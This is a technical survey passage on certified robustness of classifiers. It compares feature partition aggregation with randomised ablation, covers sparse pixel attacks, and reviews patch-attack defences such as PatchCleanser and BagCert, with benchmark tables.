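The division matters more when the data contain several such pairs. Suppose ten columns form five pairs, and in every pair the two columns differ exactly when the label is "yes". The columns are split into five groups of two. If each group contains one complete pair, all five submodels are right, and the vote of 5 to 0 has a radius of 2. If each group instead contains columns from two different pairs, all five submodels do no better than chance.

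Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend keeping useful combinations of features together as far as possible and giving every submodel a similar amount of information. If the best features were all in one group, that group's submodel would be very reliable but would still have only one vote, and each wrong vote from another submodel can cancel a right one.

### Random and regular divisions

If we know nothing about the features, we can divide them at random into groups of equal size. For images, it is better to spread each group's pixels evenly over the whole image. Neighbouring pixels often have similar colours, so a submodel learns less from pixels that are close together, and random groups have clusters in some places and gaps in others.

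Hammoudeh and Lowd's strided division assigns pixels to the groups in turn, counting row by row. With 25 groups, each submodel gets every 25th pixel. Compared with random groups, this raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST. The advantage was smaller when each submodel had very few pixels, at most 5.8 points with 115 groups on CIFAR-10.

Strides can also line up badly with the image. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so 32 groups would give each submodel a single column of pixels, and those for the left and right edges might get mostly background. Hammoudeh and Lowd omitted some especially poor choices like this from their tables. On MNIST with 80 groups, certified accuracy against one altered pixel was 68.0% with strided groups and 72.2% with random groups.

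The experiments also covered two other regular divisions. One gave each submodel a compact block of the image and did much worse than random groups, because pixels in a block resemble each other and many blocks contain nothing from the centre. The other assigned pixels to the submodels in turn, in order of distance from the centre, so that every submodel received some central ones. Strided groups gave the most consistent results.

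Strides had no consistent advantage over random division on the Weather table. They were better with 11 groups, worse with 21 and about equal with 31. The order of the columns in a table usually means little, so taking every 11th column is much like drawing a random group. Certified accuracy can still vary from one random division to another. Over ten random divisions into 11 groups, certified accuracy against four altered columns averaged 42.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points.

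### Overlapping groups

Groups can also overlap, as in finite aggregation, which Wang and colleagues developed for training rows and Hammoudeh and Lowd applied to features. This method divides the features into sT small blocks and trains sT submodels, where s is called the spread. Each submodel receives s blocks, so it still uses 1/T of the features. Each block goes to s submodels, so an altered feature still affects 1/T of the votes.

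The advantage is that the s submodels affected by one feature often disagree with each other. For a given rival, changing a vote for the winner reduces the lead by two, changing a vote for a third label reduces it by one, and a vote for the rival can't reduce it further. Altering a feature in a block can therefore reduce the lead by at most

s + (votes for the winner) − (votes for the rival),

where the votes are those of the s submodels that use the block. To certify r altered features, we calculate this limit for every block, add the r largest and check that the sum is no more than the vote gap. We have to repeat this for every rival, because the runner-up may not be the easiest label to promote.

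Suppose six submodels with separate groups cast three votes for "cat" and one each for "dog", "bird" and "fish", and ties go against "cat". The vote gap is 1, so the radius is 0. A spread of 2 gives twelve submodels. If they vote in the same proportions, with six for "cat" and two for each of the others, the gap is 3. If each block also goes to one submodel that votes "cat" and one that doesn't, an altered feature can reduce the lead over any rival by at most 3, so the radius is 1.

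Adding up the limits is safe but can underestimate the radius, because two altered features may affect some of the same submodels and the sum counts that damage twice. Finding the exact radius requires finding the smallest set of features that affects enough submodels. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* proves that this kind of problem is NP-hard when the groups overlap, because it includes partial set cover, the problem of covering a required number of items with as few sets as possible from a given collection.

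The table shows certified accuracy in Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests with plurality voting. The overlapping groups use the largest spread they tried.

| Dataset and T | Altered pixels | Random, separate | Random, overlapping | Strided, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 25 | 1 | 72.1% | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 25 | 8 | 42.5% | 45.8% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 25 | 12 | 14.2% | 12.7% | 25.0% |
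| CIFAR-10, 115 | 10 | 49.6% | 50.2% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 115 | 40 | 14.7% | 14.0% | 18.9% |
| MNIST, 25 | 1 | 93.6% | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| MNIST, 25 | 8 | 57.5% | 61.8% | 66.4% |
| MNIST, 25 | 12 | 11.3% | 10.8% | 20.1% |

Overlap helps a little against small attacks but does slightly worse than separate random groups against the largest ones, probably because the errors from double counting add up. Strided groups are usually better than either and need far fewer submodels than overlapping groups. On CIFAR-10 with T = 25, strided groups use 25 submodels, compared with 1,000 for the overlapping version in the table. The overlap experiments assigned blocks to submodels at random, so they don't show whether overlap would improve regularly spaced groups.

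On the Weather table, overlap mainly reduced the effect of an unlucky division. With 11 groups, a spread of 11 cut the standard deviation at four altered columns from 4.4 to 1.9 percentage points and raised the average from 42.5% to 44.2%.

### Spending more computation on training rows

Overlap works better for training rows because there are more of them to divide. There can't be more blocks than items, so a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels, allows a spread of at most 8 when T = 115. The dataset has 50,000 training images, so the spread can be much larger when dividing rows. With 50 groups of rows and a spread of 32, Wang and colleagues raised certified accuracy against 10 inserted or deleted images from 46.4% to 50.3%, with no loss of accuracy on clean data. This took 1,600 submodels instead of 50.

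Rezaei and colleagues made better use of the extra computation by training several networks on each group from different random starting points and averaging their scores, so that each group still had one vote. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with 50 groups of rows. All but the first train 800 networks.

| Method | Certified, 10 altered rows | Certified, 20 altered rows |
|---|---|---|
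| Separate groups, plurality | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| Spread of 16, plurality | 48.9% | 19.9% |
| Spread of 16, run-off | 51.2% | 22.1% |
| 16 networks per group, run-off | 52.7% | 27.5% |

Doubling the number of networks per group to 32 raised certified accuracy against 10 altered rows to 61.5%. The same change added only 0.1 percentage points on a dataset of street signs, so such a large gain may not be typical. Averaging would also work with groups of features, since all the networks for a group would see only that group's columns.

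A run-off on its own requires much less computation. With 250 groups, training the networks took about 3 hours, compared with about 47 hours for finite aggregation with a spread of 16.

### Submodels that withstand more than one change

All these certificates assume that a single change is enough to control a submodel's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation for attacks on training labels. For each submodel and each possible vote, the method computes the smallest number of false labels that would produce that vote. It then finds the combination of changed votes that reverses the ensemble's decision with the fewest false labels in total.

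Suppose five submodels vote 3 to 2. Counting only the votes gives a radius of 0. But if the three submodels on the winning side would need 4, 6 and 9 false labels to change their votes, an attacker needs at least 4 false labels to reverse the result, so the radius is 3.

Trying every combination would take too long for a large ensemble. Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved that it is enough to find, for each rival label, the smallest attack that lets it overtake the original winner, even if a third label would then have more votes than both. The search then becomes a version of the knapsack problem, and its running time for each rival grows only with the square of the number of submodels.

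On CIFAR-10, this method with 10 groups certified up to 26.5% more false labels at the median than the usual vote count with 1,000 groups. A large radius therefore does not always require many small groups. The submodels in this test were infinitely wide neural networks, an idealisation whose predictions can be calculated exactly without training such a network.

The method does not cover altered features. The same way of combining votes would work if we could prove how many altered features each submodel can withstand in its own group. To keep the protection against poisoning and backdoors, that proof would have to cover changes to the training columns as well as the test input.

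## Measured robustness, accuracy and cost

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared feature partition aggregation with ablation on four datasets. Feature partition aggregation had the larger median radius on all four, and its accuracy at that radius was at most six percentage points below ablation's. It also protects against more kinds of attack than ablation does.

### The four datasets

| Dataset | Task | Features | Training examples | Test examples |
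|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Classify photographs into ten classes | 1,024 pixels | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| MNIST | Classify handwritten digits | 784 pixels | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Weather | Predict the temperature to within 3 °C | 128 columns | 3,012,917 | 531,720 |
| Ames | Predict a house's sale price to within 15% | 352 columns | 2,637 | 293 |

The two tables stand in for data whose columns come from several parties, any of which an attacker might control.

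For ablation, Hammoudeh and Lowd used Levine and Feizi's training code and 100,000 random copies per prediction, with α = 0.0001. They calculated the radii twice, once with the original certificate and once with the tight one from Jia and colleagues. They tuned the number of groups T and the number of visible features e separately for each dataset. On CIFAR-10, partitioning reached its best median radius with 115 groups, or about 9 pixels per submodel, and ablation reached its best with 10 to 15 visible pixels.

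### Certifying a predicted number

Weather and Ames are regression datasets, so Hammoudeh and Lowd certify the median of the submodels' predictions instead of a winning label. This amounts to a two-way vote. For an upper limit of 18 °C, each submodel votes yes if its prediction is at most 18 °C and no otherwise, and the usual certificate for two labels applies.

Suppose the true temperature is 15 °C and 11 submodels predict 9, 10, 11, 13, 14, 15, 15, 16, 17, 17 and 20 °C. The median is 15 °C, and it counts as correct as long as it stays between 12 and 18 °C.

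| Question | Yes | No | Vote gap | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it at most 18 °C? | 10 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Is it at least 12 °C? | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The certified radius is 2, the smaller of the two. An attacker who alters three features could move three more predictions below 12 °C. Six of the 11 would then be below 12 °C, and so would the median.

A majority vote on whether the temperature lies between 12 and 18 °C would give a weaker certificate, with a radius of only 1, because seven submodels would vote yes and four no. The vote treats all predictions outside the range alike, although a prediction of 20 °C doesn't help pull the median below 12 °C.

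The same method works for ablation, using predictions on random copies in place of the submodels' predictions. In these experiments the limits depend on the true temperature, which a user would not know. A user could instead certify that the prediction stays within 3 °C of its current value.

### Median radii and accuracy

The table shows the best median certified robustness of each method. The run-off has no entries for the regression datasets because they use a two-way vote, in which a run-off changes nothing.

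| Dataset | Partitioning, plurality | Partitioning, run-off | Ablation, original certificate | Ablation, tight certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 13 | 7 | 10 |
| MNIST | 9 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Weather | 4 | – | 0 | 1 |
| Ames | 3 | – | 1 | 1 |

On MNIST, partitioning beats ablation only with the run-off. With plurality voting, its median certified robustness is 9 pixels, compared with 10 for ablation. The comparison did not include a run-off for ablation.

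The next table gives accuracy on unaltered inputs, with the median radius in brackets. The third column shows a partitioned ensemble that has fewer groups but is still at least as robust as ablation.

| Dataset | Partitioning, most robust | Partitioning, fewer groups | Ablation, tight certificate | One unprotected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.4% (13) | 75.0% (10) | 64.7% (10) | 95.4% |
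| MNIST | 87.2% (12) | 96.1% (10) | 93.1% (10) | 99.6% |
| Weather | 76.1% (4) | 85.3% (2) | 75.2% (1) | 92.6% |
| Ames | 65.5% (3) | 84.6% (1) | 67.2% (1) | 88.1% |

At a median certified robustness of 10 pixels on CIFAR-10, partitioning is about ten percentage points more accurate than ablation but about 20 points less accurate than an unprotected network. Raising the median to 13 pixels lowers accuracy by another 13 points. The loss is much smaller on MNIST, where a median of 10 pixels lowers accuracy by less than four points.

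### Medians that sit just above one half

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 13 altered pixels was 50.04%, just above the 50% needed for a median of 13. Certified accuracy at partitioning's other medians was also only slightly above 50%, at 50.5% on MNIST, 50.01% on Weather and 50.2% on Ames.

Ames has only 293 test houses. Partitioning certified 147 of them (50.2%) against three altered columns, the smallest possible majority, so its median was 3. Ablation certified 145 against two altered columns, two short of a majority, so its median was 1. If partitioning had certified one house fewer and ablation two more, both medians would have been 2.

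Certified accuracy at a fixed number of altered features is less sensitive to such accidents. The table uses the tight certificate for ablation and each method's best tested setting for each row.

| Dataset | Altered features | Partitioning | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 50.0% | 47.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26 | 38.4% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52 | 27.6% | 21.2% |
| MNIST | 4 | 88.7% | 88.5% |
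| MNIST | 12 | 50.5% | 39.4% |
| MNIST | 16 | 37.1% | 24.4% |
| Weather | 2 | 68.2% | 46.2% |
| Weather | 4 | 50.0% | 36.2% |
| Weather | 10 | 22.9% | 24.0% |
| Ames | 2 | 58.7% | 49.5% |
| Ames | 3 | 50.2% | 41.3% |
| Ames | 10 | 31.4% | 32.1% |

Partitioning still leads by about nine points on Ames in this check. On CIFAR-10, the two methods are only 2.5 points apart at 13 pixels, so the medians of 13 and 10 make the difference look larger than it is. Partitioning's lead on MNIST grows from negligible for small attacks to substantial for larger ones.

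A model that always predicts the median target value in the training data is right for 21.9% of the Weather examples and 31.4% of the Ames houses, and altering the test input can't change its predictions. Against ten altered columns, neither partitioning nor ablation does more than about two percentage points better than this, so certificates of that size have little practical value on these datasets.

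### Differences between the models

The two methods also used different types of model in the comparison on tabular data. Feature partition aggregation used boosted decision trees as submodels, which are built one after another so that each tree corrects the errors of those before it. Ablation used linear models, because training on randomly hidden columns doesn't suit trees.

When Hammoudeh and Lowd repeated the experiment with linear submodels instead of trees, partitioning had a median radius of 3 on Weather and 2 on Ames, compared with 1 for ablation on both. Accuracy at those radii was 76.2% and 66.6%, close to ablation's 75.2% and 67.2%. Trees therefore account for only one column of partitioning's lead in median radius on each dataset. Ablation can also use neural networks, which might have done better than linear models, but the experiments on tabular data did not include any.

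On images, both methods used neural networks but trained them differently. Partitioning's compact network classifies 95.4% of complete CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.0% for Levine and Feizi's. Levine and Feizi's published training settings also come from experiments with 25 to 150 visible pixels, more than the 10 to 15 that worked best here. Better training might close some of the 2.5-point gap at 13 pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd used the same training settings for every number of groups, so their results may also have room to improve.

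The comparison does not include ImageNet. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that researchers generally leave it out of work on certified poisoning defences because training takes so much computation, and partitioning would require a separate ImageNet network for every group of pixels. It is therefore unclear whether partitioning would match ablation's median of 16 pixels on those larger photographs.

All these figures, including those for ablation, come from the inventors of feature partition aggregation. As of December 2026, nobody is known to have independently rerun the comparison or repeated it with newer networks. The closest later work, by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, improves partitioned ensembles' certificates against false training labels but does not cover altered features.

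### Certification and training time

Hammoudeh and Lowd ran everything on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The certification times below are for the settings with the best median radius, and the training times are for the more robust of the two settings they timed.

| Dataset | Certifying one prediction, ablation | Certifying one prediction, partitioning | Speed-up | Training, ablation | Training, partitioning |
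|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.4 s | 7.3 ms | 743 times | 1.7 hours | 17.4 hours |
| MNIST | 0.68 s | 2.9 ms | 235 times | 15 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| Weather | 0.31 s | 0.10 ms | 3,134 times | 87 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Ames | 0.38 s | 0.35 ms | 1,082 times | 1 minute | under 1 second |

For the whole CIFAR-10 test set, certification comes to about 15 hours for ablation and 73 seconds for partitioning.

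The size of the speed-up depends partly on the number of copies, here 100,000. Levine and Feizi mostly used 10,000, which would cut ablation's time to roughly a tenth and usually reduce the certified radius only slightly. Partitioning would still be about 74 times faster on CIFAR-10.

On the image datasets, partitioning takes about ten times as long to train, because it uses 115 networks for CIFAR-10 and 60 for MNIST. Its faster certification makes up for this after about 10,500 CIFAR-10 images. The submodels can train in parallel on separate machines, and each CIFAR-10 submodel takes about nine minutes. On the tabular datasets, partitioning is faster to certify and also faster to train, because boosted trees take seconds.

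### What 1.25 million altered pixels means

Hammoudeh and Lowd state that their method certifies 41.0% of CIFAR-10 predictions against 1.25 million arbitrarily altered pixels. The pixel total is 25 pixel positions multiplied by 50,000 training images. An attacker may change those 25 positions in every training image, differently each time, and also in the test image, without changing a certified prediction.

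The altered pixels must lie in the same 25 positions in every image, so altering 26 pixels of a single training image exceeds the certificate. On Weather, 35.1% of predictions are certified against changes to seven columns, which amount to about 21 million values across roughly three million training rows.

Hammoudeh and Lowd knew of only one earlier certified defence that covers evasion, poisoning and backdoors together. It allows a total ℓ2 change of at most 3 across the training data and the test input, enough to cover three fully repainted colour pixels. A guarantee covering 25 whole positions is far more useful against a compromised sensor or data supplier, whose column is wrong in every row.

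### The gap between certificates and attacks

Levine and Feizi's MNIST classifier had a median certified robustness of 8 pixels, far below the 31 pixels that the Pointwise attack of 2019 needed to succeed. The table also includes the other classifiers in their comparison.

| MNIST classifier | Median number of pixels the attack altered |
|---|---|
| Network trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 4 |
| Ordinary network | 9 |
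| Nearest-neighbour classifier | 10 |
| Best earlier defence | 22 |
| Ablation with 45 visible pixels | 31 |

The network trained against dense ℓ∞ attacks did worse than the ordinary one, so a network that is more robust to small changes everywhere can be more vulnerable to large changes in a few places.

The figure of 31 could be too low or too high. It counts abstentions as successful attacks, and forcing a wrong label might take more pixels. It is also the best of only ten random starts for each image, and a stronger search might succeed with fewer.

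The certificate can't rise far to meet the attack either, since this classifier's largest possible radius is 11 pixels.

### What newer attacks have found

Sparse attacks have improved since 2019. σ-zero, by Cinà and colleagues, replaces the count of altered features with a smooth approximation that gradient methods can minimise. A feature changed by z adds z²/(z² + 0.001) to the total, so a change of 0.5 adds 0.996 and a change of 0.01 adds 0.09. The attack lowers this total while keeping the input misclassified, and sets changes below an adjustable threshold to exactly zero. It halved the median number of altered pixels on the MNIST network described earlier, but on a second network the median fell only from 18 to 16.

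Zhong and Liu's *Sparse-PGD* describes the gradient attack sPGD, which splits the search into the colours of the altered pixels and a mask that selects the r pixels with the highest scores. Gradient steps adjust both the colours and the scores, and the scores restart at random if the mask stops changing. The paper combines two versions of sPGD with the random search Sparse-RS in the ensemble sparse-AutoAttack, which counts an image as broken if any of the three attacks succeeds.

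In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced a single attack, GRS, to replace this ensemble. GRS starts with r altered pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. It uses the gradient to help choose which pixels to try and to set each new pixel's channels to their extremes, but it keeps a swap only if the network's measured loss moves in the attacker's favour. In 17 of 18 main tests, GRS was stronger than the ensemble or within one percentage point of it, using less than half the ensemble's maximum computation.

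The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that networks still classified correctly when each attack could alter 20 pixels. The sPGD column gives results for the stronger of that attack's two versions. sAT and sTRADES are networks trained on examples generated by sPGD.

| Network | sPGD | Sparse-RS | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine networks trained against dense attacks | 5.8–15.4% | 5.8–18.2% | 3.1–11.8% |
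| sAT | 75.0% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| sTRADES | 80.5% | 61.4% | 58.0% |

Training against dense attacks gives little protection against sparse ones. An ordinary network does even worse, classifying only 0.1% of the images correctly when GRS altered 10 pixels. Training on sparse attacks helps much more, but the measured benefit depends heavily on the attack used to test it. When GRS was changed to accept every proposed swap, sTRADES appeared to classify 87.2% of the images correctly instead of 58.0%.

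*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports 61% to 66% accuracy for four newer training methods under sparse-AutoAttack with a limit of 20. These figures predate GRS, so they may be somewhat too high.

Partitioning compares well with these results. With 115 groups and plurality voting, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 40.0% of CIFAR-10 images against 20 altered pixels. No such attack can reduce the ensemble's accuracy below that, whereas the figures for the other networks are upper limits that a better attack may lower. The certified 40.0% is higher than the accuracy under GRS of sAT and all nine networks trained against dense attacks. Only sTRADES may be more robust, and its true figure could lie anywhere below 58%. The trade-off for the ensemble's guarantee is an accuracy of 62.4% on unaltered images.

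The partitioned ensemble's accuracy under attack must lie between 40.0% and 62.4%, but nobody seems to have measured it. Hammoudeh and Lowd report only certificates, and there are no certified defences among the networks in the GRS experiments or those listed by Cinà and colleagues. Gradient attacks can't be applied directly to vote counts, because a tiny change to the input leaves the counts the same, but random search can.

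An attack designed for partitioning could need fairly little compute. Each pixel belongs to one submodel, so an attacker could try the eight extreme colours for every pixel and record which votes change. For a CIFAR-10 image, this takes 8,192 runs of a small network. Combining the most damaging pixels from different groups would then give an upper limit on the number needed to change the prediction, which could be compared with the certified lower limit.

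## Patch attacks: certificates when the altered pixels lie together

A sticker on a road sign can alter many pixels of a photograph, but they all lie in one place. In a patch attack, the attacker chooses where the altered region lies and what it contains, but cannot change anything outside it. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, cite an attack that used a square patch covering 2% of the image to reduce accuracy on ImageNet photographs to 0%.

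Certifying a prediction against one patch is easier than certifying it against the same number of scattered pixels, because far fewer attacks are possible. A 5 × 5 square can occupy 784 positions in a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image, whereas there are about 9 × 10⁴⁹ ways to choose 25 of its 1,024 pixels. Doubling the number of pixels in the image roughly doubles the number of patch positions but multiplies the number of sets of 25 pixels by about 39 million.

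### Votes from bands of columns

Randomised ablation works badly against a patch, because pixels chosen at random from the whole image are likely to include at least one from the patch. Levine and Feizi's (de)randomised smoothing instead shows the classifier a band of s neighbouring columns and hides the rest. On a 28 × 28 MNIST digit, 56 random pixels include part of a 5 × 5 patch 85% of the time. A band two columns wide also has 56 pixels, but only 6 of the 28 possible bands (21%) overlap the patch.

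The method starts a band s columns wide at each column and wraps round at the edge, so there are as many bands as columns. The base classifier labels every band, and the label with the most votes wins. A patch m columns wide touches m + s − 1 bands. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has bands four columns wide, and the patch covers columns 10 to 14. The patch touches the 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands that start at columns 7 to 14, because the band that starts at column 7 ends at column 10. The other 24 bands contain no altered pixels, so their votes don't change.

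As in feature partitioning, each changed vote can reduce the lead by two, so the prediction is safe if the winner leads by at least 2(m + s − 1) votes, or by one more if ties go to the rival. In this example the lead must be at least 16. If 25 bands vote "ship" and 7 vote "truck", the lead is 18, and the worst patch leaves "ship" ahead by 17 to 15. If the vote is 23 to 9, a patch could put "truck" ahead by 17 to 15.

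The views can also be square blocks of s × s pixels, and a patch then touches (m + s − 1)² of them. On MNIST, the best block size certified 44.0% of the validation images, compared with 53.2% for bands. A patch touched a slightly smaller share of the blocks than of the bands, but the base classifier recognised digits less well from a block.

### Counting every vote

A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 bands, so the defence can run the classifier on all of them and count the votes exactly, which makes the certificate deterministic. When Levine and Feizi estimated the votes from random bands, certified accuracy was 50.4%, compared with 57.4% for the exact count. Part of the gain comes from comparing the winning class's votes with the other classes' actual votes, which the sampled version did not do.

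The exact count also lets a band vote for several labels or for none. The classifier votes for every label whose score exceeds a threshold, and the proof still holds because a band that the patch touches can change each label's total by at most one. On MNIST, this raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%. Many MNIST bands are entirely black and would otherwise vote for an arbitrary digit. On CIFAR-10, where almost every band contains some information, the gain was less than one percentage point.

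On the CIFAR-10 test images, column bands gave a certified accuracy of 57.6% against 5 × 5 patches and an accuracy of 83.8% on unaltered images. The first certified patch defence, which carries ranges of pixel values through the network layer by layer, had reached 30.3% and 47.8% respectively.

### BagCert: local votes from a single run

Metzen and Yatsura introduced BagCert in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021). BagCert obtains all its local votes from one run of a network whose outputs each depend only on a small window of the image. The strongest CIFAR-10 version has a 32 × 32 grid of outputs with windows of 7 × 7 pixels. Every output is a 0 or a 1 for each label, so a patch can't outweigh the other outputs by making a single score very large. A 5 × 5 patch overlaps at most 11 × 11 = 121 windows.

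BagCert also uses a tighter certificate. It checks each patch position separately, keeps the votes the patch can't touch, and counts all the others for the rival. The simpler rule, which requires a lead of more than twice the number of touched votes, assumes that all those votes originally went to the winner. Suppose the winner leads by 5 and a patch can touch three windows. The simpler rule would require a lead of more than 6. But if those three windows contributed only 1 to the lead, the remaining windows contribute 4, and the patch can subtract at most 3 from that, so the winner stays ahead by at least 1.

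This check raised certified accuracy by about three percentage points without noticeably increasing the computation. BagCert certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 43 seconds, compared with 788 seconds for smoothing with blocks.

### How much depends on the shape

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared these methods with feature partition aggregation on CIFAR-10. They considered a 5 × 5 square and all eight rectangles of 24 pixels, from 1 × 24 to 24 × 1. The table shows certified accuracy.

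| Method | 24 pixels, worst shape | 24 pixels, best shape | 5 × 5 square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature partitioning, run-off | 41.6% | 41.6% | 41.0% |
| Feature partitioning, plurality | 38.5% | 38.5% | 37.8% |
| Randomised ablation, tight certificate | 37.3% | 37.3% | 36.4% |
| (De)randomised smoothing, columns | 0.0% | 72.7% | 57.7% |
| BagCert | 43.1% | 60.2% | 60.0% |

The formula for touched bands explains the range from 0% to 72.7%. With bands four columns wide, an upright patch one pixel wide and 24 high touches only 4 of the 32 bands. The same patch on its side touches 27, so even a unanimous vote can't be certified. Using rows instead of columns would protect against the flat patch but not the upright one, and the attacker can choose either.

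BagCert's results vary less with patch shape because its windows are square. Even so, a 1 × 24 pixel patch can overlap 210 windows, while a 4 × 6 patch can overlap 120. Against the worst shape, BagCert certifies only 1.5 percentage points more images than feature partitioning.

Feature partitioning's certificate counts only the number of altered pixels, so its certified accuracy is the same for every shape. It would also be the same if the 24 pixels formed several patches or lay scattered across the image, even if the attacker also altered the same positions in the training data. By contrast, eight single pixels spaced four columns apart touch all 32 bands.

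The defender thus gains 17 to 19 percentage points on the square by assuming a single patch of known shape, but with column bands the guarantee can disappear if that assumption is wrong. Feature partitioning gains nothing when the altered pixels lie together. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensemble of 180 submodels, if every 180th pixel goes to the same submodel, the 25 pixels of a square all belong to different submodels. Giving each submodel a compact block of pixels would let a patch affect fewer votes, but would make the submodels much weaker.

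### Better networks for partial images

A classifier that sees only a band or small window of an image misses most of its content, which limits accuracy on difficult photographs. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) kept the voting method but changed the base classifier to a vision transformer, which processes an image as small tiles and can leave out the hidden ones. On ImageNet, with patches covering about 2% of the image, certified accuracy rose from 13.9% in Levine and Feizi's experiments to 38.3%.

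### Hiding the patch with two masks

PatchCleanser, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), hides only a small part of the image at a time, using a set of square masks arranged so that any possible patch lies completely inside at least one of them. If neighbouring masks start t pixels apart, each must be at least m + t − 1 pixels wide to cover a patch of width m wherever it lies. For a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 photograph, 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels are enough, and each hides about 8% of the photograph.

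The method then works as follows.

1. Classify the image under each mask. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one and add every mask in turn as a second mask. If all the resulting labels agree with the first mask's label, return it.
3. If no label passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

A test image is certified if the classifier labels it correctly under each mask alone and each pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to such an image. One mask hides the patch completely, so the masked image is the same as it would have been without the attack and gets the correct label. A wrong label therefore can't be unanimous in step 1. It can't pass step 2 either, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If a wrong label is the most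 common in step 1, the mask that hides the patch still gives the correct label, and the classifier keeps giving that label whichever second mask is added. The method therefore returns the correct label in step 2, before reaching step 3.

This method needs no vote gap and works with any image classifier. The table shows results on ImageNet for a square patch covering about 2% of the image. The last row comes from *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), which trains the classifier on images with masks in especially damaging positions.

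| Defence | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (De)randomised smoothing, columns | 44.6% | 13.9% |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% |
| Smoothed vision transformer | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser, improved training | 82.4% | 64.9% |

On CIFAR-10, PatchCleanser certified 89.1% of the images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image, equivalent to a 5 × 5 square, with an accuracy of 98.7%. BagCert certified 60.0%, but some of PatchCleanser's advantage comes from using a large network pre-trained on ImageNet. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison because it uses the same base network for a recent voting defence and for PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser. Against patches covering about 2% of the image, the voting defence certified 68.6% of the CIFAR-10 images and 41.2% of the ImageNet images. PatchCURE,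 which uses masking, certified 80.9% and 53.4%.

Later work has adapted double masking to other tasks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) applies it to images with several correct labels, and *CertVLA* (2026) to models that choose a robot's actions from camera images and instructions.

### When a mask hides the evidence

A single wrong label among the 666 combinations prevents certification. This is a serious problem when a small detail determines the class, as Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of German traffic signs with a small network and 4.8% with a larger one. The small network misread about 3% of the signs when a mask was near the border and 50% to 59% when it was over the centre. With that network, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit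 signs in the test, because the limits look alike once a mask hides the digits.

Training the networks on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra masks near the centre, raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%. The masks and the proof stayed the same. The results come from 2,000 test images and one training run for each setting.

### Images that may already contain a patch

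PatchCleanser's certificate requires a clean test image and its true label. It therefore shows how often the system will withstand an attack, but not whether a patch has changed the prediction for a particular incoming image. A voting certificate can rule out such a change. If no single patch could alter the outcome of the vote on the incoming image, then the clean original, which differs from it by at most one patch, must get the same label.

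Zhou and colleagues designed MRCert so that masking defences could also certify images that already contain a patch. It tests combinations of up to four masks, because the certificate must also allow for a second patch. They attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with patches 16 pixels wide. Among the images that fooled the base network, MRCert recovered and certified the correct label for 35.1%, while PatchCURE could certify none. However, the extra masks make certification harder. On clean ImageNet photographs, MRCert's certified accuracy against patches 32 pixels wide was 39.5%, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE.

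Some systems need only a warning that an image contains a patch. This is easier to guarantee than the correct label, but an attacker can trigger warnings at will and stop the system from giving any answer. Using the same masks for both tasks on ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues reached up to 74.3% for certified detection and about 60% for certified recovery of the label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified detection to images that the classifier gets wrong or labels inconsistently under different masks.

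### A faster method with an incomplete proof

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has the highest reported figures, with 75.5% on ImageNet for patches covering 2% of the image and 96.4% on CIFAR-10 for patches covering 2.4%. It needs only one round of masks, arranged in the main experiments so that wherever the patch lies, six of them each hide it. If the predicted labels disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the method returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one.

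CertMask's four theorems all concern how the masks cover the patch. None proves that the voting rule withstands an attacker, and in the worst case it does not. Suppose 6 of 60 masks hide the patch, and those six masked images are correctly classified as "dog". The patch is at least partly visible in the other 54, so an attacker might get one of them classified as "dog" and the other 53 as "cat". "Dog" then appears seven times instead of six, and the method returns "cat". CertMask's figures are therefore not certified accuracies in the sense used here, and they can't be compared directly with PatchCleanser's.

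### Other shapes and several patches

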